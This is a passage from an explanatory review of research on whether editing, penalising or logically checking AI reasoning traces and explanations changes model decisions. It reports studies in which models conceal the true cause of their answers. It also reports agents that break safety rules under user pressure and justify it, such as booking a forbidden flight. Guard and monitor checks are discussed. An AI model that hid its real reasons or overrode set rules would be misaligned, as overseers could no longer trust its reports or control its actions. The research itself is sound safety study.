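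Both effects appeared when Mistral-7B answered commonsense questions. When the model had a strong belief, it wrote shorter traces, gave fewer reasons against the other options, and more often ended up supporting its original answer. Its answers also depended less on how relevant and explicit the trace was. These are correlations, but another experiment more closely resembled a revision constraint. Researchers gave Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B each other's traces, using only those that argued against the receiving model's first answer and contained enough information to settle the question. The models followed the trace in 57% to 83% of cases when their beliefs were weak, depending on the pairing and the set of questions, but in only 38% to 51% when their beliefs were strong.

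So a confident model may keep its answer even after reading a complete argument against it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that how much the trace contributed to answers on average did not reveal how models responded when the trace contradicted verified evidence. A test that only removes traces therefore can't show whether a corrected trace would override the rest of the input.

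### What reasoning models follow and what they report

Cox and colleagues repeated their main experiments on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Except on anachronisms, the model's answer was much harder to read before it began its reasoning trace, and steering changed only slightly more answers than random pushes. They suggest that reasoning models compute most of their answer within the trace, though the steering method may work badly on such models.

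Editing the reasoning trace directly gives better evidence. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the traces of three reasoning models and let the models continue. Each of 50 prompts asked for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and the inserted sentence told the model to leave out one item that the models almost always included. Some versions gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing.

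| Model | Item still listed, plausible reason (%) | Item still listed, extreme reason (%) | Influence disclosed, plausible reason (%) | Influence disclosed, extreme reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1 | 8.1 | 70.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 1.0 |

Without an insertion, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so text in the trace can change the answer. But each insertion contained the decision ("NO Einstein") as well as a reason for it. The experiment shows that a model will often follow an instruction in its own trace, which is easier to achieve than changing its answer with a reason alone. Leaving Einstein off a list also doesn't make the answer less accurate, since the question has no single right answer.

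The disclosure rates for plausible reasons may be too low, because Hao and colleagues report follow-up answers for all 30,000 insertions, including those that failed to remove the item. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of the plausible cases, so its disclosure rate among the lists that did change could be as high as 63%. In the extreme cases, the same correction would raise its rate only from 5.1% to about 7%. When the models didn't disclose the real cause, they gave respectable reasons instead, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. A filter on these later explanations would have flagged little, just as a check of traces alone misses an escape.

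Chua and Evans tested reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek families on exam questions and examined the traces in cases where the answer switched when a cue was added. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, the trace described its influence in 47% of cases for Qwen, 59% for DeepSeek and 68% for Gemini. The highest rate among models without reasoning training was 13%. In some of the cases where the trace didn't mention the cue's influence, the cue may not have caused the switch, since answers switched 1% to 5% of the time without any cue, compared with 10% to 30% with one.

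The results were much worse when the cue was an answer that the model appeared to have already given. Chua and Evans placed an answer that the model would not normally choose on the assistant's side of the conversation, then asked it to reconsider. The Qwen model's trace acknowledged the inserted answer's influence in 10% of cases, DeepSeek-R1's in 6%, and Gemini's in none. This closely resembles asking an assistant to review its own decision. If the agency sends back the rejection with the corrected reasons, the rejection may affect the new decision without appearing in the trace, so the agency would do better to remove both the rejection and the reasons.

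### When asking for reasons changes the choice

Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision, even if no one edits the explanation. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of gambles, where one option might be a 70% chance of $100. The models gave their choice alone, with a one-sentence justification, or with a brief mathematical one. The researchers compared these choices with those of a hypothetical agent that always takes the gamble with the higher expected payoff.

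Conversational models changed their choices noticeably. A one-sentence explanation brought most of them closer to the payoff-maximising agent, while a mathematical explanation often moved them back. Claude Haiku 4.5 became less like that agent with either kind of explanation. More than half of the reasoning models stayed stable: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think changed only when the prompt asked for mathematics.

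Ge and colleagues did not separate models that explained first from models that chose first, so the changes may have come from the explanations or only from the request for them. The experiment also used only three basic pairs of gambles. Still, it suggests that a developer who requires explanations in order to inspect a model's decisions may change those decisions.

### Justifications under pressure

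Explanations can also change with the circumstances of a task. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) user goals that conflicted with a safety rule. In one test, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. It found that every train would arrive too late, wrote that the urgency justified an exception, and chose a flight. Without the signs of urgency, it refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

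Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71.1% to 54.5%, while its rate of reaching the goal rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell further, from 69.2% to 46.8%, and it also reached its goal less often. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored each trace from 0 to 5 for how far the model recognised a rule and then gave reasons not to follow it. The average was 4.6 for GPT-4o itself and 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, whose failures Jiang and Tang attribute mainly to forgetting the rules.

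Jiang and Tang add that explanations turned into justifications even when the agents obeyed the rules. An agent might call a rule flexible, or less important than the emergency, and still follow it. They report no separate rate for these cases in their main results, so it is hard to say how common they are. If they are common, a filter for such language would stop many agents that had done nothing wrong.

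Having the agent criticise its plan before acting made little difference. GPT-4o's compliance under pressure fell from 54.5% to 52.9% and its rationalisation score rose to 4.8, while Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 32.8% to 33.4%. A separate check of the plan against the rules gave a 3.2% improvement in preliminary tests. Jiang and Tang also hid the signs of urgency and the failed attempts from the planner, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance under pressure from 46.8% to 55.8%, but GPT-4o's only to 56.1%. This suggests that, at least for Gemini, the pressure probably caused some of the violations as well as the excuses, and rewriting the excuses would not have removed that pressure.

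### Which constraints could work

If the decision comes before the explanation, editing the explanation can't change the decision, though a release check on the answer can still block it. Training on corrected explanations might affect later decisions, since the same weights produce both, but those decisions may not follow the new explanations.

If the model's answer depends on the trace, revising the trace can change the answer. The experiments suggest that adding a contrary reason works better than deleting the bad one. They also suggest checking what the model writes after the edit, because it can restore the old reason in its next sentence. Training on corrected traces is also most likely to work when the answer depends on the trace.

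In the mixed case, the developer may need to change the input as well as the trace, as Jiang and Tang did when they hid the signs of urgency. A training penalty would also have to weaken the association behind the decision, not just make the trace mention it less.

Most of this evidence comes from quizzes, lists and gambles, and none of these studies edited a trace to see whether a model would then refuse a dangerous request. A developer therefore has to test its own system. The letting agency could take a batch of rejections whose traces mention Eastfield, delete the remark about Eastfield from half of them, and reword a harmless sentence in the other half. It would then have the model decide again from the edited traces, with the old decisions removed. If deleting the remark leads to no more acceptances than rewording a harmless sentence, the remark had little to do with the rejections,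 and the agency should try taking the address off the form.

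## Can penalties on feature explanations make a classifier less biased?

Training penalties on feature attributions have made classifiers less biased in several experiments, usually with little loss of accuracy. But the gains depend on how bias is measured, and attributions can improve without the decisions becoming less biased. A penalty can change later decisions because training lowers the attribution score of a feature such as "Eastfield" by changing weights that also produce the decisions.

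### The original penalty

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) sets out how to apply these penalties to neural networks. It cites a medical model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did have a lower risk in the hospital's records because they had received better care, but using the model to decide who needed care would have endangered them.

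Their method uses gradients as attributions, so each number is the output's sensitivity to one input feature. An annotator marks the features that should not matter, and training minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes the training examples, d the features and k the possible labels. The value yₙₖ is 1 if example n has label k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that label. The value of feature d in example n is xₙ_d, and Aₙ_d is 1 if the annotator has marked that feature as irrelevant in that example and 0 if not. The θᵢ are the model's weights. The first term is the prediction error, the second penalises gradients on marked features, and the third, called weight decay, discourages large weights. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

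The penalty only shrinks gradients on irrelevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against requiring large gradients on relevant features, because they had no way to know how large those gradients should be.

Suppose the letting agency trains a model to predict late rent from two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if the applicant has missed rent before, and the second, x₂, is 1 if she comes from Eastfield. In the agency's records every tenant has both features or neither, and the tenants with both paid late. An annotator marks x₂ as irrelevant, so A is (0, 1) for every record. The model's probability of late rent is

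p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 2

With two labels, the sum inside the penalty is log p + log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to x₂ is (1 − 2p)w₂. The table compares three models on the record of one tenant who has both features, with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.0001.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction error | Penalty before λ₁ | Total loss | Predicted risk for an Eastfield applicant who never missed rent |
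|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 0.127 | 9.28 | 0.222 | 88% |
| (2, 2) | 0.127 | 2.32 | 0.151 | 50% |
| (4, 0) | 0.127 | 0 | 0.129 | 12% |

All three models fit the record equally well, so prediction error doesn't favour any of them. Weight decay slightly favours the model that splits its weight between the features. With the penalty added, the model that ignores Eastfield has the lowest loss, and the applicant with a clean record gets a very different prediction.

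Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by testing accuracy on held-out data. That can fail here because the held-out data may contain the same misleading pattern, so a model that uses the pattern scores well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. In the example, the first model's penalty, multiplied by λ₁, is 0.093, and its prediction error is 0.127. If λ₁ is far too high, the labels have little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

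### Experiments with decoys

To test the method, Ross and colleagues planted misleading features in their data. In one experiment, they added a small grey patch to a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained and tested without patches identified 96% of test digits correctly. One trained with patches reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When they marked the patches as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained without patches.

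A second experiment combined measurements of breast tumours with measurements of iris flowers, so that the species of flower matched the diagnosis. The unpenalised network classified 92% of test cases correctly, but only 81% once the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. Penalised networks scored almost the same with and without the flower measurements.

The researchers also made small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising it for relying on the corners made it switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough when every batch included annotated images.

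These results are based on test accuracy, so they show that the networks' decisions changed as well as their explanations. But the researchers knew exactly which features were misleading, and the networks always had a good alternative to those features. Removing a bias about people is harder, because a word that misleads a classifier in one sentence may be relevant in another.

### Names of social groups

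Hate-speech classifiers may learn to flag harmless text that contains words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black", because these words appear often in hateful posts. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to detect hate speech and found that it flagged a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa.

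They measured the importance of a word w by masking it:

φ(w) = E[s(x) − s(x \ w)]

Here s(x) is how strongly the model favours "hate" over "not hate" for the text x, and x \ w is the text with the word masked. E is an average over versions of the text in which another language model has rewritten the neighbouring words. The averaging isolates the word's own effect from the effect of its combination with its neighbours. The training loss then becomes

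L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

where L′ is the usual prediction error, the sum covers the group names in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn that a group name beside an insult is hateful, because the penalty applies only to what the name contributes by itself.

Kennedy and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and another on 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They penalised 25 group names for Gab and 10 for Stormfront. They counted false alarms on *New York Times* articles that contained those names (12,500 for Gab and 5,000 for Stormfront), assuming that the articles had no hateful content outside quotations. To measure how well the classifiers detected hate speech, they reported F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful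 posts that the model flags.

| Method | Gab: false alarms (%) | Gab: F1 | Stormfront: false alarms (%) | Stormfront: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no penalty | 22.2 | 67.9 | 7.7 | 55.4 |
| Group names deleted | 10.2 | 63.4 | 7.5 | 54.6 |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8 | 69.5 | 6.1 | 55.6 |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9 | 66.7 | 4.6 | 55.0 |

On Gab, the strong penalty more than halved the false alarms and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the names from the text reduced false alarms almost as much but lowered F1 by 4.5 points, mainly because the classifier missed more hateful posts. The weak penalty raised F1 and reduced false alarms by 5.4 points, slightly more than the typical variation between training runs.

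Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments, largely with the original code, and found smaller gains. On Gab, the weak penalty reduced false alarms from 29.5% to 25.4% and again raised F1. On Stormfront, the strong penalty increased false alarms from 8.1% to 9.1%. A simpler penalty, which masks the name without rewriting its neighbours, reduced false alarms on Gab to 9.8%, but F1 fell from 60.1 to 56.5. The Gab results therefore support the method in both studies, while the original study's improvement on Stormfront may have been due to chance.

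### When a constraint should help

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) analyzes when such a constraint should improve accuracy. A constraint rules out some models that fit the training data, so training is less likely to settle on one that fits by luck. But if the annotator is wrong, the constraint may rule out the best models too.

Their main result covers the model h that makes the fewest training errors among those that satisfy the constraint closely enough on a sample of annotated examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

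err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2Rₙ(H′) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

The left side is the model's error rate on new examples. On the right, h* is the best model that satisfies the constraint, and H′ is the set of all models that satisfy it. The full theorem uses a slightly stricter tolerance for h* and a slightly looser one for H′, because the annotated sample is finite. Rₙ measures how easily the models in a set can fit random labels on n examples, and it falls as the set shrinks. A good constraint lowers the second term without raising the first. If the agency's annotator marked missed rent as irrelevant, the constraint would exclude the models that best predict late rent, and the first term would rise.

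The second and third terms also fall as n grows, so a constraint should help most when labelled examples are scarce, and it did in the experiments. Imperfect annotations can still help. Pukdee and colleagues took rough explanations from simple keyword rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a good restaurant review, and their method beat the alternatives in most settings on YouTube and Yelp text. They also found that two-layer networks trained with a plain penalty satisfied the constraint less well on unseen inputs than networks trained with their own method, which alternates between fitting the labels and moving towards a model that satisfies the constraint.

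The theorem assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, which limits how well it applies to bias. In the digit experiment, the grey patch predicted the digit in the training images. The constraint therefore excluded a model that was excellent by the theorem's measure, and it helped only because the test images were different. Similarly, if the agency's staff used to record late payments more strictly in Eastfield, a model that uses the area may predict the records well. Penalizing its use of the area could then make the model fairer but less accurate when judged against those records.

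### Newer tests on language models

The most direct recent test supports the method. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, trained hate-speech classifiers on online comments with penalties on the words that identify race, gender or religion. They removed comments with slurs, because a slur is a reasonable ground for calling a comment toxic. They compared the groups' rates of accuracy, false alarms and missed toxic comments. They also swapped the group named in each comment and measured how far the model's confidence in its decision moved:

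IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

Here f is the probability of the label the model originally chose, and each x′ is the same comment with another group's name in it.

The penalties consistently reduced the differences between groups in missed toxic comments. They also reduced the effect of swapping names for race and the differences in accuracy for gender. Most lowered overall accuracy only slightly or not at all. For race and gender, BERT's false-alarm rates differed between groups by half a point or less even before the penalty, so this test provides little evidence about the harm that Kennedy and colleagues wanted to prevent.

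Wang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty separately for each measure of bias, so their results do not show that any single model improved on all of them. This matters because a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. One of their comparison methods added copies of the training comments with the group names swapped. This cut the average effect of a swap for race from 3.17 points to 0.50, but the gap in missed toxic comments between the racial groups grew from 10.0 points to 18.5.

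Wang and colleagues left out reasoning models because their predictions depended mainly on their intermediate reasoning, not directly on the input text. A penalty on the word "Eastfield" in an application form might therefore have little effect on a reasoning model that mentions the area in its trace. Penalising the trace itself has different risks.

For larger language models, some researchers use methods that need no marked words. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that first trains a model in the ordinary way and looks in the resulting weights for an unwanted pattern, such as a political slant. It then restricts the training updates so that the model does not rely on that pattern more than it did before. One test used financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users, which had shifted a model's politics on unrelated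 topics. The method constrains the weight updates directly and does not penalise an attribution.

### Attributions that look fair

The main objection to these penalties is that developers can train a model so that its attributions look fair while its decisions do not.

Something similar can happen without any intention to deceive. Researchers have used the same kind of penalty to make classifiers rely on the words people consider important, hoping this would help on unfamiliar data. *ER-Test* (2022) proposed a set of tests for whether it does. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini reported better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar text, but *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cited evidence that human rationales do not necessarily help on unfamiliar text.

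Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked whether the classifiers used the words that humans had marked. They trained a model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and penalised it when the attention in its top layer (the weight that layer gives to each word) differed from the human markings. They measured the match by AUC on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is chance. The score for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6, but the score for DecompX, an attribution method that follows information through the whole network, barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. The penalty had changed the top layer's attention but not, to any great extent, which words the model used. Average F1 on reviews from another source still rose from 91.0 to 93.1, so the improvement probably had a cause other than greater use of the marked words.

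Ferreira and colleagues did change the model's reliance on words by requiring a very close match to the human markings and using an attribution method that covers every layer. The DecompX score rose to 76.9, but F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on familiar reviews and from 91.0 to 89.6 on reviews from the other source. Their study used one model and one kind of task and did not measure bias. It does show that the attribution a developer has penalised is a poor test of whether the penalty worked.

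An attribution method that wasn't penalised in training is a better check for bias. Wang and colleagues found that attention scores became much less useful for finding biased predictions after training penalised attention. Scores based on masking words, and some based on gradients, remained useful. But when the researchers used attributions to pick the fairest of several models, no method consistently did as well as measuring the effect of swapped names on a validation set. Measuring this effect also often took less computation.

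The agency could therefore answer the objection by testing the model's decisions. It could change "Eastfield" to another area on each application and see whether the decision changes. This would catch a model that still uses the word, but not one that has learned to use the postcode instead, because the swap leaves the postcode unchanged. To catch a model that uses the postcode, the agency could compare rejection rates for applicants from Eastfield and elsewhere who have similar incomes and references. It couldn't simply compare error rates, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have paid on time.

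## Can a logic checker repair a model's moral explanations?

A logic checker can repair an explanation so that its conclusion follows from its stated reasons. In the main experiment on moral explanations, three rounds of repair raised the share of valid explanations by about 24 percentage points, but the model became only slightly better at identifying what was wrong with an act. A checker also can't test whether the reasons are true or decent, so it will accept a cruel explanation that is logically valid.

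### From a moral verdict to a proof

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) introduces Logic-Explainer, a system that combines GPT-3.5 with a solver, a program that searches for proofs. GPT-3.5 takes a statement such as "I crushed the frog", generates reasons, and identifies the norm the act violates: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty.

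GPT-3.5 then translates its reasons into Prolog, a programming language for writing facts and if-then rules. The solver adds these to a fixed set of rules about the six norms and tries to prove a violation. If it proves the violation GPT-3.5 named, the explanation counts as valid, and the system deletes any reasons the proof didn't use. Otherwise, the system keeps the reasons the solver could use, prompts GPT-3.5 for the missing ones, and has it choose the norm again. This is a revision constraint guided by a failed proof rather than by the model's own safety check.

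One of the published examples is "I left from the prison without checking out." The relevant fixed rule, with its name shortened, is

violates_authority(X, Y) ← disobedience(X), symbol_of_authority(Y)

An act X therefore violates the norm of authority if X is disobedience and its object Y is a symbol of authority. Quan and colleagues give the English reasons for this case but not the Prolog code, so the formal versions in the table are reconstructions in their format.

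| Stage | Key reason | Formal version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | A prison is an institution of authority | symbol_of_authority(Y) ← prison(Y) | No proof, because nothing establishes disobedience(X) |
| Round 1 | Leaving without permission is disobedience towards those who run the prison | disobedience(X) ← leaving_without_permission(X) | Proof found, with unneeded reasons |
| Round 2 | The same, with four of the seven reasons deleted | The same | Proof found, with every reason used |

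GPT-3.5 named authority as the violated norm at every stage, so the repairs improved the explanation without changing the decision. They also changed the story slightly. A visitor who left "without checking out" may only have forgotten to sign out, but the repaired explanation is about someone who left without permission.

### More valid explanations, similar decisions

Quan and colleagues tested the system on 166 easy and 145 hard statements from ETHICS, a public collection of everyday moral scenarios. Three annotators had labelled each statement with the norm it violated. The table gives the share of valid explanations and the F1 score for naming the right norm, averaged over the norms.

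| Method | Valid, easy (%) | Valid, hard (%) | F1, easy | F1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 22.9 | 10.3 | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, no repair | 40.4 | 31.7 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| One round | 53.6 | 41.4 | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| Two rounds | 62.0 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Three rounds | 65.1 | 55.2 | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Humans | – | – | 85.1 | 83.4 |

The often-quoted rise in validity from 22.9% to 65.1% is partly due to a different prompt, which tells the model who did what to whom. The repairs themselves raised validity from 40.4% to 65.1%. On the hard statements, they raised validity by 23.5 points but F1 by only 0.3. On the easy statements, F1 rose by 4.8 points, which would mean about eight more correct answers if accuracy rose by the same amount. The 22% improvement that Quan and colleagues report appears to be the relative gain in average F1, from 47.5 with a bare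 multiple-choice prompt to 58.1 with Logic-Explainer.

"Valid" here means only that the solver and the model reached the same norm. That norm can be wrong, and Quan and colleagues don't report how often it was. The repair prompt makes this more likely because it gives the model its own conclusion with an instruction to supply facts that would entail it, and the loop is good at finding such facts whatever the conclusion. When the researchers supplied the annotators' answer instead, the system proved 247 of the 311 cases (79%) within four rounds, compared with about 60% after three rounds when the model chose its own.

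The share of valid explanations with unneeded reasons also fell, from 86.6% to 4.6% on the easy statements. This helps readers, but it follows almost automatically from deleting the sentences the proof didn't use.

### Explanation-Refiner and its successor

*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, replaces the solver with Isabelle, a theorem prover that accepts a conclusion only if it can derive every step from stated axioms. The new system, Explanation-Refiner, uses a language model to translate an explanation into axioms and draft a proof. If a step fails, the model receives that step and the error message and rewrites the explanation, up to ten times.

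The researchers took 100 examples from each of three datasets. Explanations in e-SNLI are single sentences about image captions, those in QASC are usually two sentences about school science, and those in WorldTree are the longest, with up to sixteen sentences. GPT-4 raised the share of valid explanations on all three. On WorldTree, the system repaired 35% of explanations with GPT-4 and 29% with GPT-3.5, but with weaker models it repaired only 5% (Mixtral-8x7b and Mistral-small) or 3% (Llama2-70b).

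A successor, Faithful-Refiner, did much better. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) had the model analyse each sentence's grammar before translating it, and added checks on the translation and more detailed guidance for the proof. They also reran Explanation-Refiner on newer models. Each cell below gives the share of valid explanations before and after repair.

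| System and model | e-SNLI (%) | QASC (%) | WorldTree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36 → 84 | 12 → 55 | 2 → 37 |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o | 31 → 71 | 4 → 26 | 2 → 13 |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o-mini | 13 → 30 | 3 → 20 | 0 → 4 |
| Explanation-Refiner, Llama3.1-70b | 23 → 51 | 4 → 18 | 2 → 15 |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o | 39 → 89 | 10 → 79 | 9 → 56 |
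| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o-mini | 32 → 77 | 12 → 71 | 5 → 47 |
| Faithful-Refiner, Llama3.1-70b | 36 → 78 | 11 → 68 | 6 → 52 |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 |

The models are now old, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. They also vary in ways that have little to do with reasoning ability. For example, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 with the same system. Repair also takes many model calls. With DeepSeek-V3, Faithful-Refiner needed an average of 25 to repair a WorldTree explanation.

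These results don't show how a logic checker affects a model's decisions. The tasks did not involve moral questions, and for the science questions the researchers built the conclusion from the correct answer, so the system had nothing to decide. The researchers acknowledge that the connection between logical consistency and AI safety still needs investigation.

### Lost in translation

A solver checks a formula, which may not mean the same thing as the sentence it was translated from. In one e-SNLI example, the caption describes a bartender dressed all in black, and the conclusion is that there is a person in black. The first explanation was "A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black." The language model translated this as a claim that at least one such bartender exists, which Isabelle couldn't apply to the bartender in the caption. The second attempt failed because the explanation used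 "wearing" and the translated caption used "dress". The third changed the wording to "dressed in black", and Isabelle found a proof, although the argument had hardly changed for a human reader.

A low validity score may reflect poor translation. When GPT-4 took over the translation from Llama2-70b, the share of e-SNLI explanations repaired rose from 7% to 65%, even though Llama2-70b still revised the explanations and planned the proofs.

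Logic-Explainer has the opposite weakness. Its solver treats two terms as the same if their word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their typical use) have a similarity score of at least 0.5. In the frog example, it matched "pushing force" to "physical harm" with a score of 0.823. By that rule, nudging a dog out of a doorway would count as physical harm. In another published case, it matched "disobedience to authority" to "symbol of authority" with a score of 0.66. The solver multiplies the scores along a proof and needs a product above 0.13, so it could accept a proof with two matches of 0.5, which multiply to 0.25.

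Mistranslations can also produce proofs that look perfect. If the axioms contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Faithful-Refiner tests for this by replacing the conclusion with "False" and trying to prove that. If the proof succeeds, the axioms are contradictory and the model has to revise them. Overgeneralisation is harder to catch. "All animals are mammals" is false, but it creates a contradiction only if another axiom mentions an animal that isn't a mammal. Quan and colleagues therefore ask a language model to check words like "all" and "some" against world knowledge. When they removed this check, DeepSeek-V3's final validity rose from 95% to 96% on e-SNLI and from 90% to 93% on QASC, even though people who inspected a sample of the translations found more errors.

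*SymDiag* (2026) tries to distinguish bad translation from bad reasoning. It translates a reasoning step twice, once directly and once after restating the step more strictly, and flags the step if the two results are incompatible. This should catch unstable translations, but both translations could contain the same mistake. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) offers a mathematical proof that an agent will stay within its safety rules, but the proof's first premise has to be that the translation from ordinary language is faithful.

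### Checking a trace against a text

Some of the difficulty goes away when an authoritative text supplies the axioms. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a reasoning trace one step at a time against a source such as a tax statute. It translates each step into a logical formula. The step passes if the formulas established so far entail it, and is a contradiction if they entail its negation. If they entail neither, a language model looks for a premise in the source or in common sense. The step then passes if the premise is consistent with the earlier formulas and, together with them, entails the step. A step that still lacks support is labeled "ungrounded". The model then receives the errors and revises its trace.

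Feng and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA).

| Task | Traces that pass, before → after revision (%) | Accuracy when the first trace passes (%) | Overall accuracy, before → after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 → 60.1 | 94.1 | 75.8 → 74.1 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 → 33.4 | 84.3 | 81.4 → 82.0 |
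| SARA | 15.2 → 25.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 → 81.4 |

As with Logic-Explainer, revision improved the explanations much more than the answers. A passing trace was still evidence of a correct answer, at least for the logic puzzles, where answers with a passing trace were correct 94.1% of the time. A developer could release only answers whose traces pass, but this would withhold many correct answers. In tax law, only 13.2% of all answers were both correct and verified, so the rule would have withheld about five-sixths of the correct ones.

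Training on traces that had passed the check helped slightly more. When Feng and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on these traces, it reached 51.1% accuracy on the logic puzzles, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen traces from the same source. On biomedical questions, the difference was 1.2 points.

Several systems use written policies for safety. *ConsisGuard* (2026) requires a guard model's reasons to apply the policy correctly and its verdict to follow from those reasons. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's proposed actions rather than its reasons. For example, before a shop's assistant can exchange an order, the system checks trusted records to confirm that the order belongs to the customer. If the action breaks a rule, the system tells the agent which rule it broke and gives it a hint. *Soteria* (2026) checks a whole plan in this way before any of it runs.

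These checks constrain an agent's actions, not its explanations, so a blocked action doesn't happen however well the agent argues for it. But they can enforce only what someone can write as a precise rule. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), 74% of the security and safety requirements in three sets of agent tasks can be written this way, though a language model, not practitioners, wrote the policy for one of the three.

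### Valid is not the same as acceptable

An explanation is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, but it is acceptable only if the premises are also believable. Feng and colleagues point out that a trace from their method could pass the logic check with "the sky is purple" among its premises, so they have a language model judge the premises separately. The model rated 83.9% of the commonsense premises in the tax cases as acceptable.

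Repair can even make harmful reasoning worse by turning a prejudiced remark into a general principle. Logic-Explainer's method would prompt the letting agency's assistant for the one premise missing from its case against the Eastfield applicant, which is that the agency should reject anyone from an area with many late payers.

Fixed moral rules don't remove this risk. One of Logic-Explainer's rules makes an act a violation of sanctity if it is sexual and "deviant", and the model can supply the reasons for calling something deviant. If it supplied such reasons for sex between two men, the solver could prove that the men had done wrong. The authority rule has no exception for a soldier who disobeys an order to shoot civilians. Quan and colleagues accept that their system can't reason precisely about dilemmas and that people from other cultures might label the same statements differently. Their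 three annotators were all students in the UK. The test contained only acts that people had already judged wrong, so it could not show how often the system would label a harmless act as wrong.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) makes the most modest claim. It describes a safety check for mental-health chatbots. Clinicians wrote the rules, and anyone can recompute a verdict from a named rule and sixteen facts about the conversation. A clinician who disagrees with a verdict can trace the disagreement to a particular fact, to the rules, or to how someone interpreted a rule. The paper doesn't claim that the verdicts are always safer or that the system is clinically well validated.

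The agency could likewise write a policy that allows only income, references and payment history as grounds for rejection, and have the checker reject any step that relies on something else. The remark about Eastfield would then fail because it broke the policy, whether or not it was unfair. The assistant might still reject the applicant and cite her references, and the checker could catch a false claim about them only if it had the landlord's letter to compare it with.

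## Can a second model find or remove harmful reasoning?

The best guard models find most harmful reasoning traces in tests where about half the traces are harmful. When harmful traces are rare, most of the traces a guard flags will be harmless. A second model can also remove harmful text, but this only limits who sees it. The first model's decision stays the same unless the developer blocks its answer or has it write a new one.

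### How a guard reads a trace

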